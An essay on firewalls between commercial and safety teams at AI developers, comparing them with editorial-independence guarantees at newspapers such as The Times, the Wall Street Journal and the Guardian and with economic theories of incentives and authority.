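# Internal firewalls between commercial and safety teams at AI developers

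## What a firewall is and where commercial pressure enters

In company governance, a firewall is a set of rules that stops people from making professional judgements in which they have a commercial stake. The best-known example is the division between the newsroom and the business office at American newspapers. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposed similar protections, borrowed from bodies such as the Federal Reserve, for advanced AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The commercial side of such a company is made up of the people responsible for revenue, growth and launch dates, and the executives who direct them. The safety function is made up of the staff and committees who assess a model's dangers and advise on or decide its release.

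Tofel, in *The Time a Newspaper Stared Down the Country's Largest Advertiser*, describes the kind of decision that a newspaper firewall exists to protect. In May 1954 the Wall Street Journal had renderings of the cars that Detroit's carmakers planned to sell in 1955. June was the industry's biggest sales month, and the carmakers feared that people who saw the new designs would stop buying the old ones. The Journal printed the story on May 28. The same day, General Motors, the largest advertiser in American newspapers, cancelled all its advertising in the Journal and stopped sending the paper its weekly production figures. The immediate cancellations came to just over $11,000, but the New York Times estimated that the company had been spending at least $250,000 a year there. General Motors backed down after the Journal's publisher, Barney Kilgore, met the company's head in July and said that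 he could replace the advertising in time but did not know where he would find new editors.

A safety lead at an AI developer can face a similar choice. Suppose that three weeks before a launch, her team finds that the new model gives usable help with a step in making a biological weapon, a step that earlier models got wrong. The evidence is thin. The team has used only a few dozen test questions and hasn't checked whether a novice could follow the answers, which would take six weeks. The sales staff have promised customers a date and expect a rival to release first. She can ask for a delay, recommend a launch with extra filters, or decide that the result is too uncertain to report. Her finding would hold back the product itself, whereas the Journal's story only cost the paper a customer. If she keeps quiet, nobody outside the company is likely to learn that she had a decision to make.

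### Origins in American newspapers

The separation of news and business is younger than the American newspaper. James Carey, a professor at Columbia University's journalism school, argued in Nieman Reports' *The Business of News, The News About Business* that it was only about a hundred years old in 1998. In 1800 the most common name for an American paper was The Advertiser, and its purpose was to publish prices and quantities for merchants. The party newspapers that came later sold ideology and depended on patronage, so their newsrooms and business offices had no reason to conflict. The press needed to assert its independence from its own business office only when it broke with the parties, late in the nineteenth century. Cornia, Sehl and Nielsen (2018), in *‘We no longer live in a time of separation’*, put the roots earlier, in the market-driven press of the first half of the nineteenth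 century. Both dates could be right if newspapers came to depend on the market some decades before they built barriers against it.

By the end of the nineteenth century, advertising supplied nearly two-thirds of the revenue of most urban papers, according to the press historian Gerald Baldasty, and some advertisers used boycotts to make publishers abandon political positions. William Randolph Hearst's New York Journal lost substantial revenue this way after it endorsed William Jennings Bryan for president in 1896. Hearst was rich enough to wait, and the advertisers returned by Christmas.

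His contemporary E. W. Scripps, who built a chain of cheap papers for working-class readers, relied on organisation. As editor of the Cleveland Penny Press, he controlled a business manager who was supposedly his equal. According to EBSCO's *Edward Wyllis Scripps*, his later papers followed the rule that editors ran the paper while business managers sold advertising and subscriptions. Scripps also restricted advertising because he thought that a paper dependent on it would end up representing business elites. His papers ran to four or eight pages, and according to Baldasty, the missing revenue limited their quality as well as their size.

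The magazine publisher Time Inc. had a more formal arrangement. Its founder, Henry Luce, called the division between its editorial and business sides "church and state", with the editors as the church. In interviews for Columbia University Libraries' *Andrew Heiskell* (2006), Heiskell, a former chairman of the company, said the division existed in good part to protect editors from advertisers who threatened to withdraw. He thought Luce also wanted a structure that would survive him. In Sports Illustrated's *A Letter from the Chairman of the Board* (1979), Heiskell wrote that the editor-in-chief answered to the board of directors, not to the chairman or the president, and that the board could "exercise no immediate editorial supervision". He later told his Columbia interviewer that this rule was about as important for its symbolism as for anything else, because it showed that the editors were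 not subservient to the business people.

Cornia and colleagues describe the separation of news and business as both an ethical principle and an organisational solution, and note that commercial considerations have always crossed it. Heiskell took for granted that the editorial and business sides had to work together; if a managing editor and a publisher could not, one of them left. A firewall therefore allows the two sides to talk a great deal. It determines who holds the decision right, meaning the formal power to decide a question, as distinct from the right to be consulted on it.

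Some news executives now want much less separation between the editorial and commercial sides. Most of the 41 editors and managers whom Cornia and colleagues interviewed at 12 European news organisations in 2017 favoured closer integration, partly because they thought a newsroom that helps its company cover its costs is better protected from outside pressure, including pressure from proprietors. The journalism scholar Mark Coddington argues that the wall between the two sides let journalists avoid knowing how far commercial interests had already co-opted their work, though he also credits it with reminding them of their democratic purpose.

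### Four routes of pressure

For the purposes of a firewall, a company's owner is whoever can appoint and remove its top management, whether a family, shareholders, a trust or a nonprofit. Rules written by managers do not bind an owner for long. In the Columbia University Libraries interviews, Heiskell said there was something "slightly phony" about church and state at Time Inc., because Luce owned the company and could appear as church one day and as state the next. Scripps protected his editors from advertisers, but he kept 51 per cent of the stock and fired employees who balked at his orders. In an article about two Wilmington newspapers, the Columbia Journalism Review said that hundreds of American papers proclaimed their owners' belief in editorial freedom, but that the owners either did not mean it or meant something different by it than their editors did.

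Owners can also shape the work without intervening in individual decisions. *A Conceptual and Methodological Framework for International Comparative Media Ownership Research* (Benson, 2022) uses the media scholar Graham Murdock's distinction between operational power, which is control over how an outlet is run, and allocative power, which is control over its goals and the resources for each purpose. An owner who never mentions a story still determines how many reporters the outlet has. At an AI developer, the scarce resources include computing power, and whoever allocates it determines how much testing the safety team can do.

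Customers and advertisers apply pressure by taking their money elsewhere, and they seldom admit to punishing anyone. Time's *The Press* reported that, in the truce of 1954, the head of General Motors said the company had wanted only to protect its property rights in the designs. In 1988 the company pulled an eight-page insert from Fortune after critical articles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *GM Unhappy With Fortune Articles, Pulls 8-Page Ad*, its spokesman denied any wish to rebuke the magazine and said that running an advertisement in a negative environment was bad business. Both explanations might have been sincere. A rule against improper pressure is hard to apply in such cases because someone has to prove a motive, a problem avoided by a rule that keeps advertising staff out of decisions about stories. An AI developer's customers have little reason to object to a particular safety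 finding, which they will probably never see. They want a capable model that does not refuse their requests, and they want it by a certain date, so the pressure reaches the safety function as a deadline.

Commercial pressure inside a company can reach an employee through her reporting line, the series of managers who set her pay, her tasks and her career. Those managers can reject a budget request, move a stubborn reviewer to other work, pass her over for promotion or dismiss her, and they can give an ordinary business reason each time. Time Inc. eventually announced that it was abolishing the post of editor-in-chief and having its editors report directly to the group presidents of its divisions, with only a secondary line to a chief content officer. An AI developer may never have had a reporting line separate from the business side. Caputo found that, as of October 2024, OpenAI's leadership,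 which in practice meant the chief executive, appointed the members of the committee that reviewed safety evidence. Leadership only had to consult the board, committee membership rotated yearly, and the company's framework listed no protection against removal.

The last source of commercial pressure is the staff's own money. AI developers commonly pay employees partly in shares, and a reviewer whose savings are largely in her employer's stock has a personal interest in the launch, even if nobody pressures her. Shares could also make staff careful, since a disaster would ruin the company. Which effect is stronger depends on the size and likelihood of the losses. Suppose a reviewer has shares worth $1 million, a delay would certainly lower their value by 5 per cent, and an early release carries a 1 per cent chance of a scandal that halves it. The delay would cost her $50,000, while the early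 release would have an expected cost of $5,000 (1 per cent of $500,000). These figures are invented, and others would reverse the result, but harm to people outside the company counts in this calculation only to the extent that it moves the share price.

### From training to release

AI developers organise releases differently, but the order of work is broadly similar. Executives and research leaders first decide how large a model to train, how much computing power to use on it and roughly when to sell it. If the safety team has no part in these decisions, the company sets the launch date before anyone knows what the tests will have to cover.

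Training comes next. Research engineers first train the model to predict text, using an enormous collection of documents, over weeks or months. They then use examples and feedback to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions. Safety staff can test unfinished versions if the research team gives them access. Early tests give them more time to act on problems, but the results can mislead because later training changes what the model can do. Other employees may also start using the model at this stage, before any formal review of its release.

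When a model is nearly final, the safety team tests it for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or breaking into computer systems. Some developers also have outside assessors examine the model independently. Meanwhile, engineers train the model to refuse certain requests and add filters that block dangerous exchanges. Product managers legitimately complain that a filter that catches more attacks usually blocks more innocent users too. Each change to these safeguards requires another round of tests, and all of this happens in the last weeks before launch. A team that asked for six weeks and got two will still produce a report, but the evidence in it will be weaker, and a reader may mistake the absence of alarming results for proof of safety.

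The report then goes to reviewers, who compare it with the company's frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the developer tests for and what safeguards must be in place before release. The reviewers make a recommendation, and senior management decides. According to Caputo, OpenAI's testing team in late 2024 reported to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that chose whether to send a case to leadership and the board. Leadership made the decision, and the board could veto it. But the committee could conclude that the testers were wrong about a risk and recommend no action. The chief executive appointed the members of the groups that the board relied on for information, so the board's veto was of little use in a case that those groups had played down.

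A developer can make a model more dangerous after release by connecting it to new tools, offering it to more users or replacing it with an updated version under the same name. A product team that classes such a change as minor may never ask for a safety judgement. This is the hardest failure of safety judgement to detect afterwards, because a review that nobody requested leaves no record. When an executive overrules a written recommendation, the document remains, and even a rushed test produces a thin, dated report.

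### The parts of a firewall

A company can assemble a firewall from seven parts. Few companies use all of them.

- Separate reporting line: the people who make the judgement answer to someone outside the commercial side, usually the board.
- Protected budget: the commercial side cannot cut their money, staff or computing power in response to a finding.
- Decision right: they, or a body independent of the commercial side, can settle the question and not merely advise on it.
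- Removal protection: the company can dismiss them only for stated reasons or with an independent body's consent.
- Guaranteed access to information: they can see the models, records and plans that they need without asking permission each time.
- Publication of decisions: the company must disclose what they concluded and what management then did.
- Outside review: an organisation independent of the company checks the judgement or the way in which the company reached it.

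The Federal Reserve, which Caputo takes as a model, combines several of these. Its leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the bank funds itself from interest on government securities instead of asking Congress for money. For OpenAI's safety groups, Caputo proposed protection from removal, appointments that the board must ratify, and a fund that does not depend on the company's growth. Benson notes that Swedish law gives each newspaper's "responsible editor" full authority to decide what the paper prints. Some French newspapers let journalists veto an owner's choice of editor-in-chief.

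The parts depend on one another. A board with a veto needs someone to tell it about problems, and a reviewer with a direct line to the board may not use it if her manager can then dismiss her. None of the seven parts covers a reviewer's own shares in the company, so the company needs a further rule on what its safety staff may own or how it pays them.

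## The theory of separation and its costs

### Pay and unmeasured work

Rules about pay matter because most jobs consist of several tasks, and an employer can measure some far better than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) works out the consequences, starting with a proposal by some reformers to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to respond by drilling the basic skills tested and neglecting curiosity and creative thinking, which tests measure poorly. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her students answers to the statewide test to improve her own rating.

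An AI developer can easily measure whether a model shipped on time and how many people use it. Measuring how carefully someone looked for dangers is much harder, because a careful search and a careless one can both find nothing.

In a simple version of the theory, a worker divides her effort between a task that her employer can measure and one that he can't, and he pays her a commission on the first. If the measurement is exact, the best commission is

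B₁ − (d × B₂)

where B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured task, and d is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. Suppose the two values are 5 and 8. If the tasks did not compete for her attention, the employer should pay a commission of 5. If each extra unit of measured work displaces half a unit of the other, the best commission is only 1. At three quarters of a unit it is below zero, and since a worker can often lower her own measured results for free, the sensible choice is a fixed salary. She will still do some work, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people work willingly up to a point and let the employer decide how to divide that effort.

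Holmstrom and Milgrom used the theory to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward a builder for finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant. A bonus for speed would take the builder's attention away from workmanship, which a homeowner can't measure well. Contracts for commercial buildings often include such clauses, and they attribute this to the buyers' ability to specify and monitor quality. By the same reasoning, a launch bonus at an AI developer does less damage when the company has good tests for dangerous capabilities.

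Where good tests don't exist, the employer can divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that an employer with two identical workers and many tasks does best to give one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and the other the tasks that are hard to measure, with weaker ones. This is probably the clearest theoretical argument for a separate safety function. Engineers can receive bonuses for launches if someone on a fixed salary looks for the dangers. But the result depends on the employer being able to split the tasks, and Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that employers often can't. For example, a factory worker paid by the piece can always work faster by taking less care. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is likewise building the product and making it safer at the same time, so the two tasks can't be given to different people.

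### Formal and real authority

A reviewer with the right salary still needs somebody to act on her findings. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike until somebody investigates them. They prefer different projects, but each benefits somewhat from the other's favourite. If the superior has investigated the projects herself, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate has the information, he proposes his favourite, and she accepts it because choosing blindly could turn out much worse.

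Suppose a company's board discovers the facts for itself in 10 per cent of cases, while management knows them in 90 per cent. Management then gets its way in 81 per cent of cases (90 per cent of the 90 per cent in which the board is ignorant), even though the board has the right to decide every case. Time pressure makes this worse. A superior can learn more by waiting, but she gives up revenue in the meantime, so the sooner a product will become obsolete, the sooner she stops checking and approves the proposal. Superiors with too many subordinates have the same problem.

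Aghion and Tirole note an exception in a footnote. The superior's right is empty only if she would rather accept any serious proposal than do nothing. If some proposals would hurt her, and the subordinate can prove that his would not, she can refuse to approve anything until he does. A board that knows nothing about a new model can still insist on seeing evidence before release. How much this helps depends on whether the board can verify the evidence. Test results can prove that a model failed a test without proving that the testers looked in the right places.

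In theory, subordinates also have less reason to investigate if they expect their superior to overrule them. Giving them the final decision therefore increases their effort but reduces the superior's control. Management that routinely overrules its safety reviewers should expect them to find fewer problems.

Independence also affects what people tell their superiors. Subordinates may withhold information that would help their superior investigate, since she could use it to overrule them, but independent staff do not have this worry. Aghion and Tirole found that independent staff share more when the two sides' interests are far apart. When interests are close and sharing takes some effort, subordinates may share more, because they want their superior to choose well. So the same change in a reporting line could improve communication at one company and damage it at another. Aghion and Tirole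 also cautioned that independent staff might withhold information to bargain for higher pay.

### The cost of buying silence

Separation can also mean spreading the evidence among several bodies. Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, asked when a government can profitably pay news outlets to suppress a story. In their theory, all the outlets learn something damaging about the government and can prove it. Those that publish split the audience and its revenue equally. The government can offer each outlet a benefit, such as a bribe or a helpful regulation, to stay silent.

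The government has to pay each outlet as if it were the only one with the news, because an outlet that publishes while the others keep quiet gets the entire audience. Compensating each outlet for only its share of the revenue is not enough. If there are n outlets, the whole audience is worth a, and it costs the government τ to give an outlet a benefit worth 1, then silencing them all costs n × τ × a. The government will pay this only if remaining in office is worth at least that much.

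Suppose the audience is worth 10, each unit of benefit costs the government 2, and staying in office is worth 110. Silencing each outlet then costs 20, so the government will pay 100 to silence five outlets. If there are six, silencing them all would cost 120, so it pays nobody and the story comes out.

Ownership affects the calculation through τ. An owner with other businesses is easier to influence because the government can help those businesses in many ways. Until 2003, for example, the Fiat group controlled two of Italy's top three national newspapers, and a carmaker could benefit from import restrictions, subsidies for new cars or spending on roads. Besley and Prat expected outlets with many private shareholders to be the hardest to influence and state-owned outlets the easiest, unless their governance protects them, as the BBC's does. A government can also reward friendly outlets with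 access, such as exclusive interviews. This works less well as outlets multiply, because an interview is worth little to an outlet when all the others have it too.

The theory applies to AI developers only by analogy. If one internal team holds all of a company's evidence of danger, the company has only one party to silence. Outside assessors add to that number only if they have the evidence themselves, are free to publish it and gain something by publishing. If the developer can veto publication, or if the assessors depend on it for their next contract, silencing ten of them may be nearly as easy as silencing one.

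### Safety teams as independent agencies

Caputo drew on American administrative law but addressed the same dependence on other people's information. He argued that an AI developer needs protection both on the board and in the teams inside the company, because even an independent board committee does little if the chief executive's appointees supply its information. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, OpenAI's board had formal authority in 2024, but the chief executive had much of the real authority.

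Caputo therefore wanted to free the people who inform the board from the chief executive's control. If the board ratified the members of the Safety Advisory Group, they would not owe their posts to the chief executive alone. Removal protection and separate funds would let them disagree with him without risking their jobs or budget, and they would report directly to the board. Caputo also objected to rotating members yearly, because a committee that keeps changing has little chance to build institutional memory.

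Caputo conceded that independent teams create friction and use money and time that could otherwise go to developing useful products. In administrative law, critics of independent agencies say that they drain "energy in the executive", and American courts have become more sympathetic to that objection since the Supreme Court decided *Seila Law v. CFPB*, a 2020 case about the removal of an agency's head. Caputo argued that the objection is weaker for a company, because a president and an independent agency are both supposed to serve the public, whereas an AI developer's commercial aims can diverge from the public good. He still thought that external regulation was necessary and preferable to relying on companies to govern themselves.

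The comparison with agencies is weak in one respect, because Congress would have to change a statute to remove the Federal Reserve's protections, while a board can often rewrite a company policy at a single meeting. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, whom Caputo cites, argued that no internal team will last unless something in the company's basic structure can counterbalance the chief executive. Removal protection in a policy document is much weaker than the same protection in a charter or an employment contract.

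### A release decision in numbers

In a hypothetical example, a developer is ready to release a model that has a 10 per cent chance of causing a public loss of 100. Delaying the release would remove the danger but cost the company 6. The expected public loss from release is 10, which is more than the cost of delay, so delaying is better for society as a whole.

The company, however, would bear only 30 per cent of the loss, through lawsuits, lost customers and so on. Its expected loss is 3, which is less than the cost of the delay, so it ships. This can happen even if everyone at the company is honest and correct about the risk. The company would delay only if it bore more than 60 per cent of the harm.

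The example can also include a reviewer who can block the release. She gives harm to the public a tenth of the weight she gives to her own losses, so preventing an expected public loss of 10 is worth 1 to her. Her job is worth 10 to her. If blocking the release carries a 20 per cent risk of losing her job, her expected loss is 2, and she lets the release go ahead. If protection against removal cuts that risk to 2 per cent, her expected loss falls to 0.2, and she blocks the release.

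That assumes she has the decision right. If she can only advise, and management follows her advice one time in ten, she can expect to gain 0.1 by speaking and lose 0.2, so she stays silent even though she is protected from removal. Removal protection and decision rights each lose some of their value without the other, at least for someone who cares this little about strangers. A reviewer with a stronger conscience would need less of both.

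Protection can also go too far. With these numbers, the reviewer blocks a release whenever the probability of disaster is higher than the probability that blocking will lose her the job. The right threshold is 6 per cent. If her job risk is 20 per cent, she lets through many releases she should stop. If it is 2 per cent, she blocks a release with a 4 per cent chance of disaster, although the expected public loss from the release is 4 and the loss from delay is 6. She blocks too much because she bears none of the loss from delay, and a protected guardian of a company's mission can do real harm in this way. One remedy is to give the reviewer a protected right to report the danger and have somebody else, also independent of the commercial side, weigh it against the delay.

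### The case for integration

The argument for separation assumes that the reviewer knows about the danger, which supporters of integration doubt with good reason. Developers make many of the choices that determine a model's dangers long before release, such as what data it learns from and which behaviour its training rewards. A safety researcher who sits with the engineers hears about these choices while they are still easy to change. A separate reviewer may first see the model a few weeks before launch, when she can only approve it, ask for more filters or hold it back. When OpenAI placed its safety teams under its research leadership in July 2026, its research chief gave a similar reason, saying that safety work should have an "earlier and more direct role", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026).

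Embedded safety staff can also fix the problems they find. A fix early in training may cost the company almost nothing, so it causes no conflict with the commercial side and nobody has to risk their job. Many dangers may never require a veto if the right person is working on the team.

Separation may make engineers less careful, since they can treat danger as another department's problem. Coddington thought the newspaper wall similarly let journalists ignore commercial influence. A company that follows Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice on dividing jobs will also give its engineers strong incentives for speed, which could leave the reviewers with more dangers to catch.

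Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula also supports integration. In it, effort on one task can make the other easier. An engineer who has spent months improving a model's coding probably needs less time than an outsider to work out how the model could attack a computer system. In that case d is negative, and rewarding the measured task increases the unmeasured work. With the values used earlier and a d of minus one half, the best commission rises from 5 to 9. Whether launch bonuses harm safety work therefore depends on how the two kinds of work interact, which may differ between people who test for biological risks and those who train models to refuse requests.

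Whether a separate or an embedded reviewer stops more dangers depends on how many each detects and how many of those each blocks. Suppose a separate reviewer detects 50 per cent of dangers and always blocks the release, while an embedded one detects 90 per cent but gives way to her colleagues half the time. The separate reviewer stops 50 per cent of all dangers and the embedded one 45 per cent. The embedded reviewer would stop more if she blocked at least 56 per cent of the dangers she found, so a small change in her willingness to object can decide which arrangement is better.

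Embedded reviewers can fix dangers early, which favours embedding them. If a reviewer detects 90 of 100 dangers, quietly fixes 30 during training and blocks half of the remaining 60, she stops 60 in total. But her detection rate may fall. Someone who shares an office, a manager and a bonus with the people she checks may come to see fewer things as dangers, and no record would show the change.

A company can also use both kinds of reviewer. If a separate reviewer examined everything the embedded one had let through, and still detected half of the dangers in it, the two together would stop 72.5 per cent (the first 45, plus half of the other 55). That is probably too optimistic, because the dangers the embedded reviewer missed are likely to be hard for anyone to find, and her colleagues may hide the ones they decided to tolerate. The company also has to pay for two sets of staff and accept more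 delays. Even so, anything the second reviewer catches adds to the total, so the combination can stop fewer dangers than the embedded reviewer alone only if she becomes less careful because she knows somebody else will check.

### How evidence could contradict these theories

If launch bonuses draw effort away from safety work, teams with them should leave more dangers for outsiders to find after release than similar teams on fixed salaries. Equal results would suggest that the two kinds of work help each other, or that staff care enough about safety to ignore the money. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from another industry, a study of electronic component makers by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein. It found that difficulty in measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor of whether a company employed its own sales force or used independent representatives. This fits the theory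 that people whose work is hard to measure should be employees with weak incentives. But the finding only concerns how companies organise such work, and doesn't show that strong incentives would have made staff neglect any of it.

Aghion and Tirole's theory implies that boards without their own sources of information will rarely overrule management, and will do so even less as deadlines approach. The theory would be wrong if such boards turned down releases as often, and with as much justification, as boards with their own investigators. Counting refusals is not enough to test this because, as Aghion and Tirole point out, staff who expect a refusal may never make the proposal. An unused veto could therefore have no force, or it could be deterring proposals. They suggest also looking at whom the decisions benefit and whom people in the organisation try to win over.

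Besley and Prat predicted that outlets with concentrated ownership or close ties to the state would suppress more bad news. In a comparison of 88 countries, they found that heads of government had been in office for an average of 12.4 years where the state owned a large share of the newspaper market and 5.2 years elsewhere. Corruption was also higher in the first group, at 3.7 against 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 6. The pattern was similar where a few newspapers dominated the market. They called this evidence crude and did not claim that it showed cause and effect. A corrupt, long-lived government may have had time to take over the press. Besley and Prat also acknowledged other theories in which more outlets lead to more bias, for example because readers prefer news that confirms their beliefs.

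Caputo's proposal depends on reviewers being afraid of losing their jobs. If they are, protecting them from removal should increase the number of adverse findings that reach the board. If the number doesn't change, the reviewers may lack information, expect nobody to act on their findings, or sincerely agree with the commercial side, and each case would need a different protection.

Supporters of integration have to show that a developer finds more dangers, or finds them earlier, after merging its teams, and that any drop in the share it acts on does not cancel the gain. An outsider could check this from records of when staff found each danger and what management did about it. A list of the problems the company fixed would not be enough, because it leaves out those that staff found but management accepted.

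## Written guarantees to editors and how owners tested them

An editorial guarantee is an owner's written promise, in a contract, charter or legal undertaking, not to direct news coverage. News companies have made such promises since at least the 1930s, and some of their owners later wanted to do things the promises ruled out. The resulting disputes come closest to a practical test of protection against removal, decision rights and outside review.

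### Promises made at a sale

Rupert Murdoch already owned The Sun and the News of the World when he agreed to buy The Times and The Sunday Times in January 1981, and the British government made its consent conditional on protection for their editors. Times Newspapers Holdings' *The Future of Times Newspapers* (1981) lists the terms. Neither the proprietor nor the management could instruct the editors on the selection and balance of news and opinion. The editors could print news that conflicted with the proprietor's commercial interests, refuse any advertisement and choose their own staff. Nobody else could give journalists orders without the editor's authority. The board still set the annual budget, after consulting the editors.

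Six independent national directors, outsiders who sat on the holding company's board, had the job of enforcing these terms. The company needed most of them to agree before it could appoint or remove an editor, and they could arbitrate disputes. The company wrote the terms into its articles of association and deposited them with the Secretary of State for Trade.

The guarantees were tested within a year. Murdoch had moved Harold Evans from editor of The Sunday Times to editor of The Times. *Sir Harold Evans* (Ponsford, 2012) reports what both men told the Leveson Inquiry, a public investigation of the British press, in 2012. Evans said that Murdoch was a good owner for six months, but that relations worsened in late 1981 as the paper criticised Margaret Thatcher's economic policy. By Evans's account, Murdoch began summoning his staff without telling him, and the two men almost came to blows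 over an article by the economist James Tobin. After The Times ran two pages on the military coup in Poland, Murdoch showed Evans the short item in The Sun and told him that was all anyone needed. Murdoch testified that he had never tried to influence the paper's editorial line, and that he got rid of Evans because he had heard that the staff were close to insurrection.

Murdoch needed the independent directors' agreement to dismiss Evans, but Evans formally resigned. According to an account quoted in the London Review of Books' *Cross Words*, Evans's deputy, Charles Douglas-Home, and his managing editor offered their resignations early in 1982. The chairman refused them, asked Evans to resign instead and chose Douglas-Home to succeed him. Evans held out for a few days, and NZPA's *'Times' editor seeks directors meeting* reported that he hoped to meet all the independent directors. The Times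 confirmed on 15 March that he had gone. The directors never voted on his removal and only had to approve his successor.

Two weeks before Evans resigned, the Conservative MP Jonathan Aitken called the guarantees unenforceable in Parliament and spoke of "make-believe" (Hansard, 1982). The trade secretary, John Biffen, replied that an editor who thought his independence infringed could have gone to the directors. Astor (1982), in *Owners and Editors*, later asked why Evans had not done so. An appeal would have been a poor remedy for an editor whose own deputy had turned against him. Even if Evans had won, he would have had to go on working for the same owner, with a budget set by the owner's board. The next year another minister said that, as far as he knew, the company had complied with its undertakings (Hansard, *Times Newspapers Ltd*), but Evans told the Leveson Inquiry that their value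 had been zero.

Bagnall, Eccles and their fellow directors told the inquiry in October 2011, in *Witness Statement*, that no editor had ever used the right of appeal. They thought that an owner with strong views was unlikely to nominate an editor with very different ones, and that he could get rid of editors without dismissing them. They saw themselves as a deterrent, like a nuclear weapon, and noted that both papers had reported freely on phone hacking at the News of the World.

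In January 2013 the directors used their power over appointments to withhold approval of John Witherow, the company's choice to edit The Times, while they discussed its request to loosen the undertakings. News UK's *Statement on appointment of The Times editor* argued that the papers needed strong leadership in the meantime. Witherow became acting editor, so the company's candidate ran the paper during the delay, and the directors confirmed him later that year.

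In 2019 the government let the two papers share journalists. Two years later News UK, the Murdoch company that publishes them, asked to be freed from the undertakings. According to UK Parliament's *Media Update* (2022), the competition authority found that this would help the company's finances considerably, and the media regulator expected little effect on the range of voices in the British press. The editors and the independent directors supported the request. In *Annex C Letters from Editors and INDs*, Likierman wrote on the directors' behalf that assurances in the editors' contracts would protect the editors best. The government agreed to the request in February 2022. The directors left, and according to Press Gazette's *Directors purge Times and Sunday Times after Murdoch legal undertakings end*, News UK proposed a committee of at least three people to mediate disputes about independence.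 The editors now depend on contracts with their employer, which they would have to enforce themselves.

Murdoch offered a similar arrangement in 2007, when his News Corporation bought Dow Jones, the publisher of the Wall Street Journal. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Conflicts at Dow Jones*, the Bancroft family, who controlled Dow Jones, first asked for a separate board on which five directors from outside News Corporation would have the sole right to hire and fire the top editors. They settled for a special committee of five outsiders who could only approve or reject the company's choices. The International Business Times' *Dow Jones pact gives group power to OK editors* noted that Evans and others were already saying the Times version had failed.

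The contract between News Corporation, Dow Jones and the committee was much more thorough than the Times undertakings. The company needed the committee's consent to appoint or remove the Journal's managing editor, its editorial page editor or the managing editor of the Dow Jones news service. To prevent indirect removal, the contract also required the committee's approval for a large pay cut, a transfer to another city or a material change of duties if it could amount to constructive termination, which means making a job so much worse that the law treats the person as dismissed. The managing editor had authority over all news decisions.

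Each committee member received $100,000 a year. Members chose their own successors, subject to the company's reasonable objections, and had full access to its records and staff. They could hire lawyers and investigators at the company's expense, publish their findings in the Journal and sue for breach. The agreement would bind any buyer of the newspaper, and changing it required the consent of at least four of the five members. The contract lacked only two of the seven parts of a firewall, a protected budget and a separate reporting line. The company had the final say on the budget, and the managing editor still answered to the publisher, whom Murdoch appointed.

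Marcus Brauchli, the managing editor, resigned on 22 April 2008, four months after the takeover. In his letter to the staff, printed in Talking Biz News' *Brauchli submits resignation letter to staff members* (2008), he wrote that the new owners should have an editor of their choosing and that they had scrupulously avoided imposing political or business views on the coverage. According to a magazine report relayed by Talking Biz News, publisher Robert Thomson and the chief executive of Dow Jones had told Brauchli that month that they would prefer to choose their own editor. He left with compensation and a post as an adviser to News Corporation.

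The committee learned of Brauchli's resignation from Murdoch by telephone, the day before the announcement. Columbia Journalism Review's *WSJ committee Must Prove Its Mettle* (2008) quoted the committee's complaint that such late notice "failed to meet the letter and the spirit of the agreement", and its conclusion that there was no practical way to "unresign" him. Brauchli answered that he had no duty to report a voluntary resignation. The contract contained no procedure for voluntary resignations, but its clause on constructive termination gave the committee grounds to investigate whether this one was voluntary. Jane Kirtley, a scholar of media law, had doubts that it was. The committee did not go to court, and Columbia Journalism Review reported that it approved Thomson as the new managing editor within weeks.

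Jack Shafer, media critic of the online magazine Slate, compared the episode with Evans's departure and saw in both a big shove followed by a settlement, according to Talking Biz News' *Shafer* (2008). An owner who pays an editor to leave does not need the committee's consent to a dismissal. The editor also has a financial reason to call the departure voluntary, so the committee loses its best witness. An AI developer that promised not to dismiss its head of safety without the board's consent could get round the promise in the same way. A better rule would require the independent body to interview the person and approve any settlement before the departure took effect.

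Neither case proves that the owner went on to control the news. In 2011, during the phone-hacking scandal, the Dow Jones committee reported that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing at The Wall Street Journal (Insurance Journal, 2011). But the committee had failed to notice that the paper's managing editor was being pushed out, so it might have missed smaller problems too.

### Guarantees built into ownership

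If the body that enforces a guarantee to the newsroom also owns the paper, there is no separate owner to break it. John Scott, whose family owned the Manchester Guardian, transferred the shares to the Scott Trust in 1936, partly because inheritance taxes might otherwise have forced a sale. The trust exists to secure the paper's financial and editorial independence in perpetuity, and its trustees enforce that guarantee themselves. They appoint the editor, who traditionally receives a single instruction, to carry on the paper "on the same lines and in the same spirit as heretofore".

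In 1966, when the Guardian was losing money, Laurence Scott, the chairman of the company that ran it, pursued a merger with The Times. The editor, Alastair Hetherington, opposed the plan with the support of Richard Scott, the chairman of the trust, which had more power than the company's management. The merger did not go ahead.

In 2024 the trust itself came into conflict with journalists when it agreed to sell The Observer, the Guardian's Sunday sister paper, to Tortoise Media, a young online news company. Journalists at both papers went on strike for four days in December, but the trust went ahead and took a minority stake in the buyer. Management argued that the sale would bring The Observer new investment, while the strikers doubted that Tortoise could afford to support it. The trust's purpose concerned the Guardian, so it could sell The Observer without breaking its own rules, and the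 staff could not appeal to anyone above the trustees.

The news agency Reuters gave the job of protecting its independence to trustees who were separate from its owners. In 1941 the British newspapers that owned the agency agreed on what became the Reuters Trust Principles, which committed it to integrity, independence and freedom from bias, and ruled out its passing into the hands of "any one interest, group or faction". When Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, it issued a single founders share to a company controlled by independent trustees. The share lets the trustees outvote all other shareholders on changes that threaten the principles. Reuters's rules also barred anyone from holding 15 per cent or more of its shares.

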